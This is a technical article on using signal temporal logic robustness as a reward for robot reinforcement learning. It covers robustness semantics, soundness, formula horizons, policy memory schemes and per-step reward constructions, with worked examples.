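# Signal temporal logic robustness as a reward for robot learning and control

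## Signal temporal logic and the robustness degree

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary continuously over time, such as a robot's position or the voltage in a circuit. An STL formula is either true or false of a given trajectory. A separate set of rules gives each trajectory a number called the robustness degree, or robustness. This number is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and its magnitude grows with the margin by which the trajectory meets or misses the requirement. Robotics researchers use robustness as a reward, so that a learning program tries out behaviours and comes to favour those with high robustness.

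STL belongs to a family of temporal logics that computer scientists developed for checking software and hardware. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events but not how much time passes between them, and metric temporal logic adds time intervals. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL, which uses numerical conditions on signals as its building blocks, so that a program could check the output of a simulation automatically. Their later paper *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* illustrates the language with a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Each time a trigger rises, the signal must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

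### Formulas and their truth

A signal is a function of time. For a robot, it is usually the trajectory of the state, which may include position, velocity and joint angles. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition that some function f of the state is at least zero. For example, "at least 0.5 m from the obstacle" becomes f(x) ≥ 0, where f(x) = distance to the obstacle − 0.5 m. The value of f at one moment is the margin, which measures how far the condition is from switching between true and false.

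"And", "or" and "not" combine predicates as in ordinary logic. The temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until" carry a time window from a to b, measured from the moment of evaluation. Formulas can be nested, so "eventually, within 600 time units, always for 300 time units" is a valid requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds the whole language from predicates, "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". This version also allows windows with no end.

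The table sets out when each kind of formula is true at time t, with the matching rule for robustness, written ρ.

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, from a to b | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over that window |
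| eventually φ, from a to b | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over that window |
| φ until ψ, from a to b | ψ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to t′ | max over t′ of: min of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) from t up to t′ |

### From truth to a number

These rules are the classical semantics of robustness. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) worked them out for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated them for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, in a form that shows how they come from Boolean logic. If "true" is +1 and "false" is −1, then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum, and "not" is a change of sign. "Always" is an "and" over many moments, and "eventually" is an "or" over many moments. Robustness uses the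 same operations but applies them to the margins themselves instead of only their signs.

Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle for 10 s and come within 0.2 m of a charger at some time in those 10 s. In STL:

always, from 0 to 10 s, (distance to obstacle − 0.5 m ≥ 0)
and
eventually, from 0 to 10 s, (0.2 m − distance to charger ≥ 0)

The two requirements joined by "and" are called conjuncts. Suppose that over the 10 s the robot's closest distance is 0.8 m to the obstacle and 0.15 m to the charger. The robustness of the first conjunct is the lowest obstacle margin of the run, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The robustness of the second is the highest charger margin, 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. The overall robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.05, so the robot meets the requirement with 5 cm to spare at the charger. If the robot's closest distance to the charger were 0.25 m instead, the charger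 margin and the overall robustness would both be −0.05. The robot would fail by 5 cm, however well it kept clear of the obstacle.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle until it comes within 0.2 m of the charger, and a sensor records three samples. The obstacle margins are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the charger margins are −1.0, −0.3 and 0.05, so the robot reaches the charger at the third sample. The robustness rule of Donzé and Maler counts the obstacle margins only before that sample, which gives min(0.05, 0.4, 0.1) = 0.05. The rule in Tumova and colleagues also includes the obstacle margin at that sample, which gives −0.2. The difference mostly disappears for continuous signals, but for sampled signals it can change whether the formula counts as satisfied, so anyone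 who trains on an "until" formula has to know which convention the software follows.

### Soundness

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call a score sound if it is at least zero exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. A learning program can therefore use a sound score in place of the original requirement, since any trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula.

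The classical semantics have this property everywhere except at zero. Renganathan (2026) gives an example in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*. If the predicate is x ≥ 5 and x equals 5, the margin is 0 and the predicate is true. Its negation also has robustness 0, since −0 = 0, but is false. Fainekos and Pappas trace the problem to lost information: a point on the boundary of a region has distance zero to it whether or not the region includes its boundary. Positive robustness therefore implies satisfaction and negative robustness implies violation, but zero is inconclusive. Current learning work uses the same grammar and recursion, and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a 2026 paper on rewards for STL tasks, relies on the first implication. Noisy measurements are rarely exactly zero, so the gap matters more in proofs than in robot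 training.

### What the number guarantees

The sign settles whether the trajectory meets the requirement. What the size means depends on the functions inside the predicates.

Fainekos and Pappas wanted to separate trajectories that satisfy a requirement comfortably from those that barely do. They show two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely rises above 10, so a little bounded noise can make it fail. To measure this margin, they define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. They then take the distance from a signal to the nearest signal for which the formula has the opposite truth value.

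In general one cannot write down the set of all signals that satisfy a formula, so this exact distance is out of reach. The recursion gives a usable substitute, provided that the function in each predicate is a signed distance: the distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the condition holds, positive inside the region and negative outside. Under that condition Fainekos and Pappas prove that the size of the recursive value never exceeds the exact distance. (They reserve the name "robustness degree" for the exact distance and call the recursive value the "robustness estimate". Most later authors use the first name for the second thing.)

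The robot example meets the condition if the obstacle and the charger are points and the state is the robot's position. A robustness of 0.05 then means that every trajectory that stays less than 5 cm from this one at all times also meets the requirement. No larger margin would work here, because a disturbance that shifts the robot slightly more than 5 cm directly away from the charger throughout the run keeps it outside the 0.2 m circle.

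In other cases the estimate is too cautious. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 forever and the formula "always (p or q)", where p holds between −1 and 2 and q holds between −2 and 1. Together the two regions cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by 2 before violating the formula. The recursion yields only 1, because it measures the distance from 0 to the edge of each region separately. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the estimate equals the exact distance for a satisfied formula that contains only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates. An underestimate is less informative than the exact distance, but it is still a valid lower bound on the true tolerance.

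With arbitrary predicate functions, robustness can instead overestimate how much displacement the robot can tolerate. Engineers often write conditions with squared distances, which are smoother. "Distance squared − 0.25 ≥ 0" is true exactly where "distance − 0.5 ≥ 0" is. But at 0.8 m from the obstacle, its value is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, even though a push of 0.3 m is enough to bring the robot to the limit. The theorem that Donzé and Maler state covers this general case, but it bounds changes in the values of the predicate functions, not in the state. The verdict stands as long as no function value changes by as much as the robustness. If no function value changes by more than L per metre of displacement, dividing the robustness by L gives a tolerance in metres. Without such a bound, the sign of the robustness is still correct, but its size has no physical meaning.

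Much of the learning literature uses it in this looser way. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes robustness as only approximately a signed distance. In one of its test problems, a cart balances a pole, and the formula requires the cart always to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12° of vertical. Robustness is the minimum of a displacement margin and an angle margin, so the choice of units helps determine which one sets the score. It can never exceed 0.1 in this task, because a perfectly centred cart is only 0.1 from its limit.

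The guarantee has two further limits, even with true signed distances. It applies only to trajectories that stay close to the recorded one, and does not ensure that a controller will keep the robot close when the wind blows or a wheel slips. It also covers displacement in space but does not directly cover delay. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some time within a window. The first is positive for most of the window, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak and so have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness for such cases, which measures how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. Work on rewards has mostly used the spatial version.

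*RTAMT* (2025), a paper on software that monitors robots and other systems as they run, points out that robustness in discrete time takes account only of the sampled instants. A robot could in principle clip the obstacle between two samples. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions that rule this out, chiefly that the signal must not move further between samples than its robustness allows. If the robot in the example moves at no more than 1 m/s and a sensor records its position every 0.1 s, it is never more than 5 cm from a sampled position, so an obstacle margin of 0.3 m at the samples is more than enough.

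### Horizon

The horizon of a formula is the length of signal needed to evaluate it. A formula about the next 10 s, for example, has no definite value after 4 s. A predicate has horizon 0 because it depends on a single moment. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and" and "or" take the larger of the two horizons they combine. "Always" and "eventually" with a window from a to b add b to the horizon of the formula inside. As Renganathan explains, the inner formula may need to be evaluated as late as b, and its own horizon extends from there. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines the horizon of "until" as b plus the larger of the two inner horizons.

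The robot-and-charger formula has a horizon of 10 s. When temporal operators are nested, their horizons add. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses the task "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes along a mission of 10 minutes". In STL this is "always, from 0 to 7 minutes, both (eventually, from 0 to 3 minutes, in A) and (eventually, from 0 to 3 minutes, in B)". The inner part has a horizon of 3 minutes, so the whole formula has a horizon of 7 + 3 = 10 minutes. Of the paper's two sample trajectories, one keeps up the visits and has robustness 0.35. The other has robustness −1 because it misses region B in the first three minutes, and no later behavior can make up for that.

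Before the horizon has passed, one can still compute a range for the final robustness. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) takes this robustness interval from the monitoring literature and uses it during learning. Suppose that after 4 s the robot has come no closer than 0.8 m to the obstacle and 1.2 m to the charger. The obstacle conjunct can end between −0.5 (a collision) and 0.3, and the charger conjunct between −1.0 (no further approach) and 0.2 (direct contact). The final robustness must therefore lie between −1.0 and 0.2. Such a range can be too wide to be very useful as feedback until late in the run.

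### Robustness as a reward

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule, called a policy, by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action chosen by the policy and receives a numerical reward. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run, or episode, often with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor. Most methods assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Aksaray and colleagues use Q-learning, one of the oldest such methods, which keeps an estimate of the future reward for every state-action pair and corrects that estimate after each step.

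Robustness does not fit this scheme neatly. It is computed from nested minima and maxima over a whole trajectory rather than a sum over steps, so in its simplest use the learner receives it once per episode, as a terminal reward. The right action may also depend on whether the robot has already been to the charger, which the learner cannot tell from the robot's current position. Finally, the minimum has no derivative where two margins tie, which is inconvenient for gradient-based methods.

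Robustness distinguishes between trajectories that fail the formula, whereas a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure does not. This matters early in training, when nearly every trajectory fails. A run that comes within 0.25 m of the charger and a run that never gets closer than 3 m would both receive 0 under the binary reward, which would give the learner no basis for preferring the first. If both runs keep clear of the obstacle, their robustness values are −0.05 and −2.8. For this reason, Varnai and Dimarogonas describe robustness as a general form of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate feedback so that learning converges sooner.

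Hand-written rewards can also be graded, but maximizing them does not guarantee that the robot completes the task. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives the standard example of an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up and so learns to make messes first. A sound score prevents one version of this failure, because no trajectory that violates the formula can score above zero. It does not help if the formula leaves out something the designer cared about.

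Li and colleagues used truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) in their experiments. TLTL is closely related to STL and scores finite trajectories of any length with the same minima and maxima, but it does not require time bounds. They argued that a robot learning to put a beer in the fridge should not fail because a designer had to guess a deadline for opening the door.

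## What the policy must remember

For most STL formulas, the right action depends on what the robot has already done and how much time is left, as well as on the current state. Researchers therefore add some record of the past to the state. The kind of record determines which formulas the learner can handle and how many situations it has to explore.

### One position, two right actions

Suppose the robot in the previous section's patrol task, "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes along a mission of 10 minutes", makes one decision per minute. It moves on a track of three cells, with A and B at the ends and C in the middle, and must move to a neighbouring cell every minute. It can satisfy the formula only by shuttling from end to end.

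Two robots can both be in cell C at minute 5 and need opposite actions. One has visited A, C, B, C, A, C at minutes 0 through 5. It was last at B at minute 2, so it has to go to B next, or the window from minute 3 to minute 6 will contain no visit to B. The other has visited B, C, A, C, B, C and has to go to A next, because it was last at A at minute 2.

A policy that sees only the cell cannot get both runs right. If it always moves from C to B, it never goes back to A. If it chooses at random, it has to pick the right move at minutes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. When half the runs start at A and half at B, no choice of odds gives a success rate above 1 in 32. More training does not help, because Q-learning would keep a single value for "in C, go to B", averaged over the runs in which that move was right and those in which it was wrong.

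When there is a deadline, the best action also depends on the time left. Suppose the direct path to the charger takes 3 s and passes 0.6 m from the obstacle, while a detour takes 7 s and stays 1 m away. With 8 s left, the detour is better because it allows a robustness of up to 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the direct path. With 4 s left, only the direct path can satisfy the formula. Aksaray and colleagues conclude that the policy for a nested formula needs both a stretch of recent history and the remaining time.

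### Storing the recent past

Their remedy is to make the recent past part of the state. They consider formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula. To evaluate the inner formula once, the learner needs all the samples within its horizon h. If Δt is the time between decisions, the number of samples is

τ = ⌈h / Δt⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up and the 1 is there because both ends of the window count. The inner part of the patrol formula has a horizon of 3 minutes, so τ = 4 at one decision per minute. The new state consists of the last four positions, and each move drops the oldest and adds the newest. Aksaray and colleagues call the enlarged decision process a τ-MDP.

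Each such state is enough to compute the robustness of the inner formula over one window. The robustness of the whole formula is the lowest or highest of these values. If the formula has no nesting, h is 0 and τ is 1, so the state is unchanged.

The drawback is that with m positions there can be up to m^τ histories. One of the paper's tests uses a 4 × 4 grid and windows of two steps, so τ = 3. There are 16³ = 4,096 sequences of three cells, but the robot can only stay put or move to a surrounding cell, so it has 4 options in a corner, 6 on an edge and 9 in the interior. Counting the ways into and out of the second cell in each sequence gives 4·4² + 8·6² + 4·9² = 676 possible histories, the number the paper reports. Windows of three steps would raise it to 4,624. A neural network can take the window as one long input, which grows only in proportion to τ, but it still has to learn which parts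 of that input matter.

Aksaray and colleagues train a policy that does not receive the time left, although their own argument implies that it should. They drop this input when they replace the whole-trajectory objective with a sum of exponential rewards, one per step. Over a mission of fixed length, the best action for such a sum can still depend on the number of steps remaining, so their method solves this part of the problem only approximately.

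### Flags

Most of the stored window is irrelevant to the patrol robot, which only needs to know how long ago it visited A and B. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replace the window with one number, called a flag, for each inner "always" or "eventually". Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use whole numbers for the flags, which makes the rules easier to follow. For an inner window of T steps:

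- The flag for "eventually" jumps to T + 1 whenever the condition holds and otherwise drops by 1, stopping at 0. The condition held at least once in the last T + 1 samples exactly when the flag is above 0.
- The flag for "always" rises by 1 whenever the condition holds, stopping at T + 1, and falls to 0 as soon as the condition fails. The condition held throughout the last T + 1 samples exactly when the flag is T + 1.

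For the run that starts at A on the three-cell track, the two flags develop as follows.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | A | C | B | C | A | C |
| Flag for A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Flag for B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The zeros at the start are harmless because the first window is not complete until minute 3. At minute 5 the flag for B is 1, so the robot has to visit B on its next move. In the run that starts at B, the two flags are swapped, so the robot has to visit A instead. The flags therefore distinguish two histories that have the same cell and time.

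Venkataraman and colleagues scale their flags to lie between 0 and 1. Their printed update rule has minimum and maximum swapped. Each flag takes as many values as its window has samples, so the number of states is the number of positions multiplied by the window lengths, whereas the τ-MDP raises the number of positions to a power. They tested a patrol formula on a 36-cell grid with nine actions. With two-step windows, the Q-learning table had about 2,900 entries with flags and 17,000 with histories, and 10,000 training episodes took 6 minutes with flags and 21 with histories. With four-step windows, the times were 18 and 290 minutes. With five-step windows, training with flags took 24 minutes, while the history version needed about 8 million entries and exceeded the software's memory limit.

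The drawback of this saving is that flags record whether a condition held but not by what margin. They are enough for maximizing the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run meets the formula, but not for maximizing robustness. The best margin over the last four samples cannot be updated from the previous best alone, since that previous best may have come from the sample that just left the window. Venkataraman and colleagues leave robustness to future work.

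Flags also cover only part of STL. The formula must have an outer "always" or "eventually" applied to an "and/or" combination of inner "always" and "eventually" conditions on predicates. It can't include "until" or a third temporal layer. Kalagarla and colleagues also require all the inner windows to have the same length, but in return their version is exact. They add a flag for the outer operator that records whether the inner formula has held in every window so far (for "always") or in at least one (for "eventually"), and they let the policy depend on the step number. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the outer flag is 1 at the end, so they can minimize a quantity such as fuel use while keeping the satisfaction probability above a chosen level.

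### Clocks and recurrent networks

A simpler addition is a clock, which gives the policy the step number along with the state. *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a time-dependent policy of this kind instead of storing histories or flags. A clock lets the policy track deadlines but not what the robot has already done. On the three-cell track, a policy with only a clock can learn the right schedule for runs that start at A, but it will then fail every run that starts at B, so it can succeed in at most half of all runs.

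Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, measured how much each kind of memory contributes. Their method picks a specific time for each subgoal, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and trains a policy to keep to that schedule. The state includes the step number, the number of subgoals reached so far and a flag for each constraint the robot must not break. They trained a simulated point robot on ten formulas, with the same reward terms in each condition. Without any of this memory, the policy satisfied the formula in 11% of tests. Adding the step number raised this to 48%, and adding the flags as well raised it to 85%. The method does not handle "always eventually" formulas, so it cannot be used for the patrol task.

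A recurrent neural network can learn what to store in its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and updates with each observation. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) uses such a network because an STL controller has to depend on the whole trajectory so far. This approach doesn't restrict the formula, but the hidden state isn't guaranteed to keep the information the formula requires.

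Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a recurrent network on the patrol formula, with steps in place of minutes. The network learned to imitate 1,000 successful trajectories produced by an optimizer, and in testing it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting positions. A small network with two layers of 64 units can therefore hold the necessary memory. However, imitation gave this network the correct action at every step, whereas in reinforcement learning a network has to learn from the reward alone which past events matter.

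### Reward machines with clocks

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the robot, changes state when certain events occur, and determines the reward. The policy takes the machine's state as input along with the robot's, so the machine also serves as memory. For "first A, then B", three machine states are enough: neither visited, A visited, and both visited in order.

Designers often write these machines by hand. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses short STL formulas as the events in a hand-built machine. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks that the machine can test and reset. It treats all clock values above the largest constant in the machine as equal, so the number of states stays finite when time advances in whole steps. For the patrol task, such a machine could use one clock for the time since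 A and another for the time since B, the same information that the two flags hold.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead derives the machine from the formula, although Liu et al. and Meng et al. had both written that STL has no automaton for this purpose. The paper adapts a 2017 translation for a related logic, which produces a one-clock alternating timed automaton. "Alternating" means the automaton can branch in two ways. At an "or", one branch has to succeed, and the learner picks it as an extra action. At an "and", every branch has to succeed, so the automaton splits into copies, each of which can reset its own clock.

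In the patrol task, one copy would represent the outer "always" and keep running. Every minute until minute 7, it would start new copies for "A within 3 minutes" and "B within 3 minutes", with their clocks at 0. Each of these copies succeeds when the robot reaches its region and fails if its clock passes 3. The memory is a list of each copy's state and clock value. Flags need less memory for this formula because a visit to A makes all the open copies for A succeed, so only the oldest one matters.

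The list can also handle rules such as "whenever the robot has visited a target, it must return to the centre within 30 steps". The deadline runs from the earliest target visit since the robot last returned to the centre. A flag that records the latest visit to the centre does not store the time of that target visit.

The reward depends on how far a predicate is from its boundary, as well as on whether it is true. Each copy carries a share of a total weight of 1, and the reward at each step is proportional to the weight in accepting states. The machine treats a predicate near its boundary as only probably true. In the paper's worked example, the robot must return to the region between 3 and 5 within one time unit whenever it leaves. At position 3.1 the robot is inside, but the machine assigns this a probability of only 0.6. The other 0.4 of the weight goes to the case where the robot has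 left, and half of that starts a timer. By the fourth observation, a weight of 0.1 has failed permanently, even though the robot has stayed in the region since it first entered. The reward therefore encourages the learner to stay away from the boundary.

Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return below 1 is much less informative, because each split at an "and" divides the weight equally. Suppose the robot is clearly outside the region at five separate observations and gets back in time after each. The copy for "always" then has 1/32 of the weight. If the robot leaves a sixth time and never returns, it violates the formula but loses at most 1/32 of the reward per step.

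The table compares the methods on the patrol formula, with a 36-cell grid, one decision per minute and windows of 3 minutes.

| Memory | Size for the patrol task | Formulas covered | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cell only | 36 states | Some without nesting or deadlines | Fails on the patrol task |
| Last four cells (Aksaray and colleagues) | 14,884 states | Two temporal layers | Exact for inner robustness, but omits the time left |
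| Two flags (Venkataraman and colleagues) | 576 states | Two temporal layers | Exact for inner truth, but omits margins and the time left |
| Flags, outer flag and step number (Kalagarla and colleagues) | Up to 2,700 states at each step | Two temporal layers, equal inner windows | Exact for truth |
| Step number only | 396 states | Those that a fixed schedule can satisfy | Cannot tell A-last from B-last |
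| Recurrent network (Liu and colleagues) | Two layers of 64 units | Any, in principle | No guarantee |
| Clock list (Bozkurt and colleagues) | A few open clocks at a time | Full STL, judged at the observed moments | Return of 1 guarantees satisfaction |

For some formulas, the clock list can grow without limit. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries in their experiments and count any overflow as failure. The guarantee still holds, but some achievable tasks may become impossible for the learner.

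They tested the method on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a robotic hand. In each task, a position signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder version added the rule about returning to the centre within 30 steps. The comparison policies received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal, or used a recurrent network. On the easier version, the reward machine soon reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the alternatives in four of the five tasks. On the harder version, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near 1.

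The experiment does not isolate the effect of memory, because the comparison policies also had a different reward, the robustness computed at each step. The machine's list of 50 entries also contains more numbers than a stack of 50 signal values, so any advantage in memory must come from how the list organizes the past. The tests by Meng and colleagues suggest that the reward accounts for a good part of such differences in performance. When they kept the step number and the flags but used robustness as the only reward, the success rate fell from 85% to 12%, about the same as with no memory.

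## Paying a whole-trajectory score one step at a time

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the return, the sum of the rewards from each step, while robustness is calculated from nested minima and maxima over the whole run. As Aksaray and colleagues point out, robustness is undefined until the formula's horizon has passed, so there is no obvious reward for an action the robot has just taken. One can give a single reward at the end of the run, or give a reward at each step and hope that the total ranks runs in the right order.

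Two runs past an obstacle show how the total can go wrong. The robot must always stay at least 0.5 m away, and a sensor records its distance ten times. On the narrow run it is 0.6 m away at every sample, so each margin is 0.1. On the wide run it is 1 m away at every sample except the fifth, when it is only 0.3 m away, so nine margins are 0.5 and one is −0.2. The narrow run satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1, while the wide run violates it with robustness −0.2.

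### A single reward at the end

The simplest scheme pays nothing until the last step T and then pays the robustness of the whole run:

r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = ρ(run).

When all episodes have the same length, this terminal reward optimizes expected robustness exactly, because discounting shrinks every episode's reward by the same factor. When episodes can end early, discounting distorts the objective. It shrinks later scores more, so the learner can increase its return by ending episodes with positive scores sooner and prolonging those with negative scores.

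The main drawback is the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused the result. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that a single score influences all the states of an episode equally. On the wide run, one sample out of ten determines the score, but the reward doesn't identify which one. Many learners train a critic, a network that predicts the return from the current state, and a good critic can trace a low score to the step where the prediction dropped. However, the critic must also learn from one number per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, discounting shrinks that number to 0.7% of its size in the return for the first action.

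This seems to matter a lot. In the earlier ablation by Meng and colleagues, the success rate was 12% when robustness was the only reward.

### Adding up the scores of short windows

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead score short stretches of the run. They consider formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ" with no end time. They drop the outer operator and, once the robot has completed a stretch ending at step j, give each step t in it the reward

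r_t = ρ(φ, samples t to j).

Each step therefore gets a score for what happened soon after it. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compare this to n-step learning, which estimates the value of a state from the next n rewards instead of waiting for the episode to end.

They wanted to prevent a form of reward hacking in the cart-pole task. The usual reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is nearly upright and the cart is on its track. A controller can earn the full reward while the cart drifts slowly sideways, because the episode ends before the cart reaches the edge. Their formula requires that the cart always stay within 0.5 units of the centre, that the pole stay within 2° of vertical, and that the cart eventually slow almost to a stop. These requirements are easy to write in STL, and the learner gets feedback on them throughout the run.

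But the learner now maximizes a sum of inner scores without the outer operator, so "always φ" and "eventually φ" produce the same reward. In the obstacle example, φ is a single predicate, so the reward at each step is the margin. The narrow run earns 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and the wide run earns 9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so the learner will prefer the wide run even though it violates the formula.

Keeping the "always" inside the window helps if the window is long enough. If the reward is the lowest margin in the last few samples, starting when the first window is full, the breach lowers the score of every window that contains it.

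| Samples per window | Number of windows | Total for the narrow run | Total for the wide run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With these margins, the window puts the two in the right order only if it covers more than about a third of the run, however long the run is. For a single breach near the middle of 100 samples, the window must cover at least 37. A window this long brings back the memory problem from the previous section, because the reward depends on everything inside it.

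Summing margins causes a different problem for "eventually", because it rewards lingering, which the formula does not require. Suppose a robot must come within 0.2 m of the charger at some time, so that the margin is 0.2 m minus the distance. One robot stays 1 m away for nine samples and touches the charger for one. Another parks at the charger for all ten. Both have robustness 0.2, but their margins sum to −7.0 and 2.0 respectively. This is harmless if the robot has nothing else to do, but it is a drawback if the robot must go on to another place. The sum can also favour failure. A robot that stays 0.3 m from the charger for all ten samples never satisfies the formula, but its total of −1.0 is higher than the −7.0 of the robot that touched the charger once.

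A window shorter than the inner formula's horizon changes the task further. In their second test, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh require a simulated quadrotor to come within 5 cm of a goal within 5 seconds. The simulation runs at 200 steps per second and the window is 100 steps long, so each score covers at most the next half second. The reward therefore depends mainly on how close the drone already is to the goal. This is reasonable for flying to a point, but it barely reflects the 5-second deadline.

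### Exponential rewards

Aksaray and colleagues also pay at every step, but they choose the reward so that the sum approximates the correct maximum or minimum. Let ρ_1 to ρ_n be the inner formula's robustness at successive steps. For "eventually", the score of the run is the largest of them. A standard approximation of the maximum, called log-sum-exp, is

max(ρ_1, …, ρ_n) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βρ_1) + … + e^(βρ_n)),

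where a larger β brings the two sides closer. Taking a logarithm and dividing by β do not change which run comes first, so one can leave both out and maximize the sum of exponentials. That sum has the form that Q-learning needs. The rewards are

- for "eventually φ": r_t = e^(βρ_t)
- for "always φ": r_t = −e^(−βρ_t)

The argument holds for a deterministic system. If outcomes are random, the policy with the highest expected sum may not have the highest expected robustness, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

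For "always", the exponential penalizes a deep breach far more than a thin margin. With β = 10, the narrow run earns −3.7 and the wide run −7.4, which is the right order. With β = 1, they earn −9.0 and −6.7, so the violating run ranks higher again. The order changes at a β of about 7.5. The designer doesn't know this threshold in advance, because it depends on the margins and the length of the run.

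A very large β creates a numerical problem because the rewards then differ by many orders of magnitude. At β = 50, the value Aksaray and colleagues use, the one breach on the wide run brings a penalty of about 22,000, while a step with a margin of 0.5 brings a penalty of about 10⁻¹¹. In their first test, a robot on a 36-cell grid has to reach a corner region where the best cell has robustness 1.5. The reward for being in that cell is e^75, or about 4 × 10³². They acknowledge that larger values of β make Q-learning converge more slowly. Their learner stores its estimates in a table, and a neural network would have more trouble with such a wide range of rewards.

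The method nevertheless worked in Aksaray and colleagues' small tests. In the harder one, a robot on a 16-cell grid had to visit each of two regions at least once in every window of two steps. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.93. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 runs. They also trained a version that replaced each inner robustness value with 1 for true or 0 for false, and it succeeded in 73.2%. They attribute the gap to the graded reward, which gives partial credit to a policy that almost alternates between the regions.

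The method does not cover the earlier task of avoiding the obstacle and reaching the charger, because that task joins an "always" and an "eventually" with "and" instead of having a single outer temporal operator.

### Paying for changes in the score

A sum can reproduce a minimum or maximum exactly if each reward is the change in the score so far:

r_t = (score of the run up to step t) − (score of the run up to step t − 1).

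When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel and only the final one remains. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for objectives of many kinds. For the two that matter most here, the first reward is the first margin, and the later rewards are

- for a minimum: r_t = min(0, new margin − lowest margin so far)
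- for a maximum: r_t = max(0, new margin − highest margin so far)

The wide run now receives 0.5 at the first sample, −0.7 at the fifth and 0 at the rest, for a total of −0.2. The narrow run receives 0.1 at the first sample and 0 afterwards. Each total equals that run's robustness. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected return equals the expected score for every policy, even when outcomes are random, so this scheme avoids the flaw in the exponential reward.

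It also removes the incentive to linger. A robot that approaches the charger from 3 m away receives a reward at each step equal to the distance it closes, then receives nothing for staying. Leaving and coming back adds no reward either, since only a new closest approach counts.

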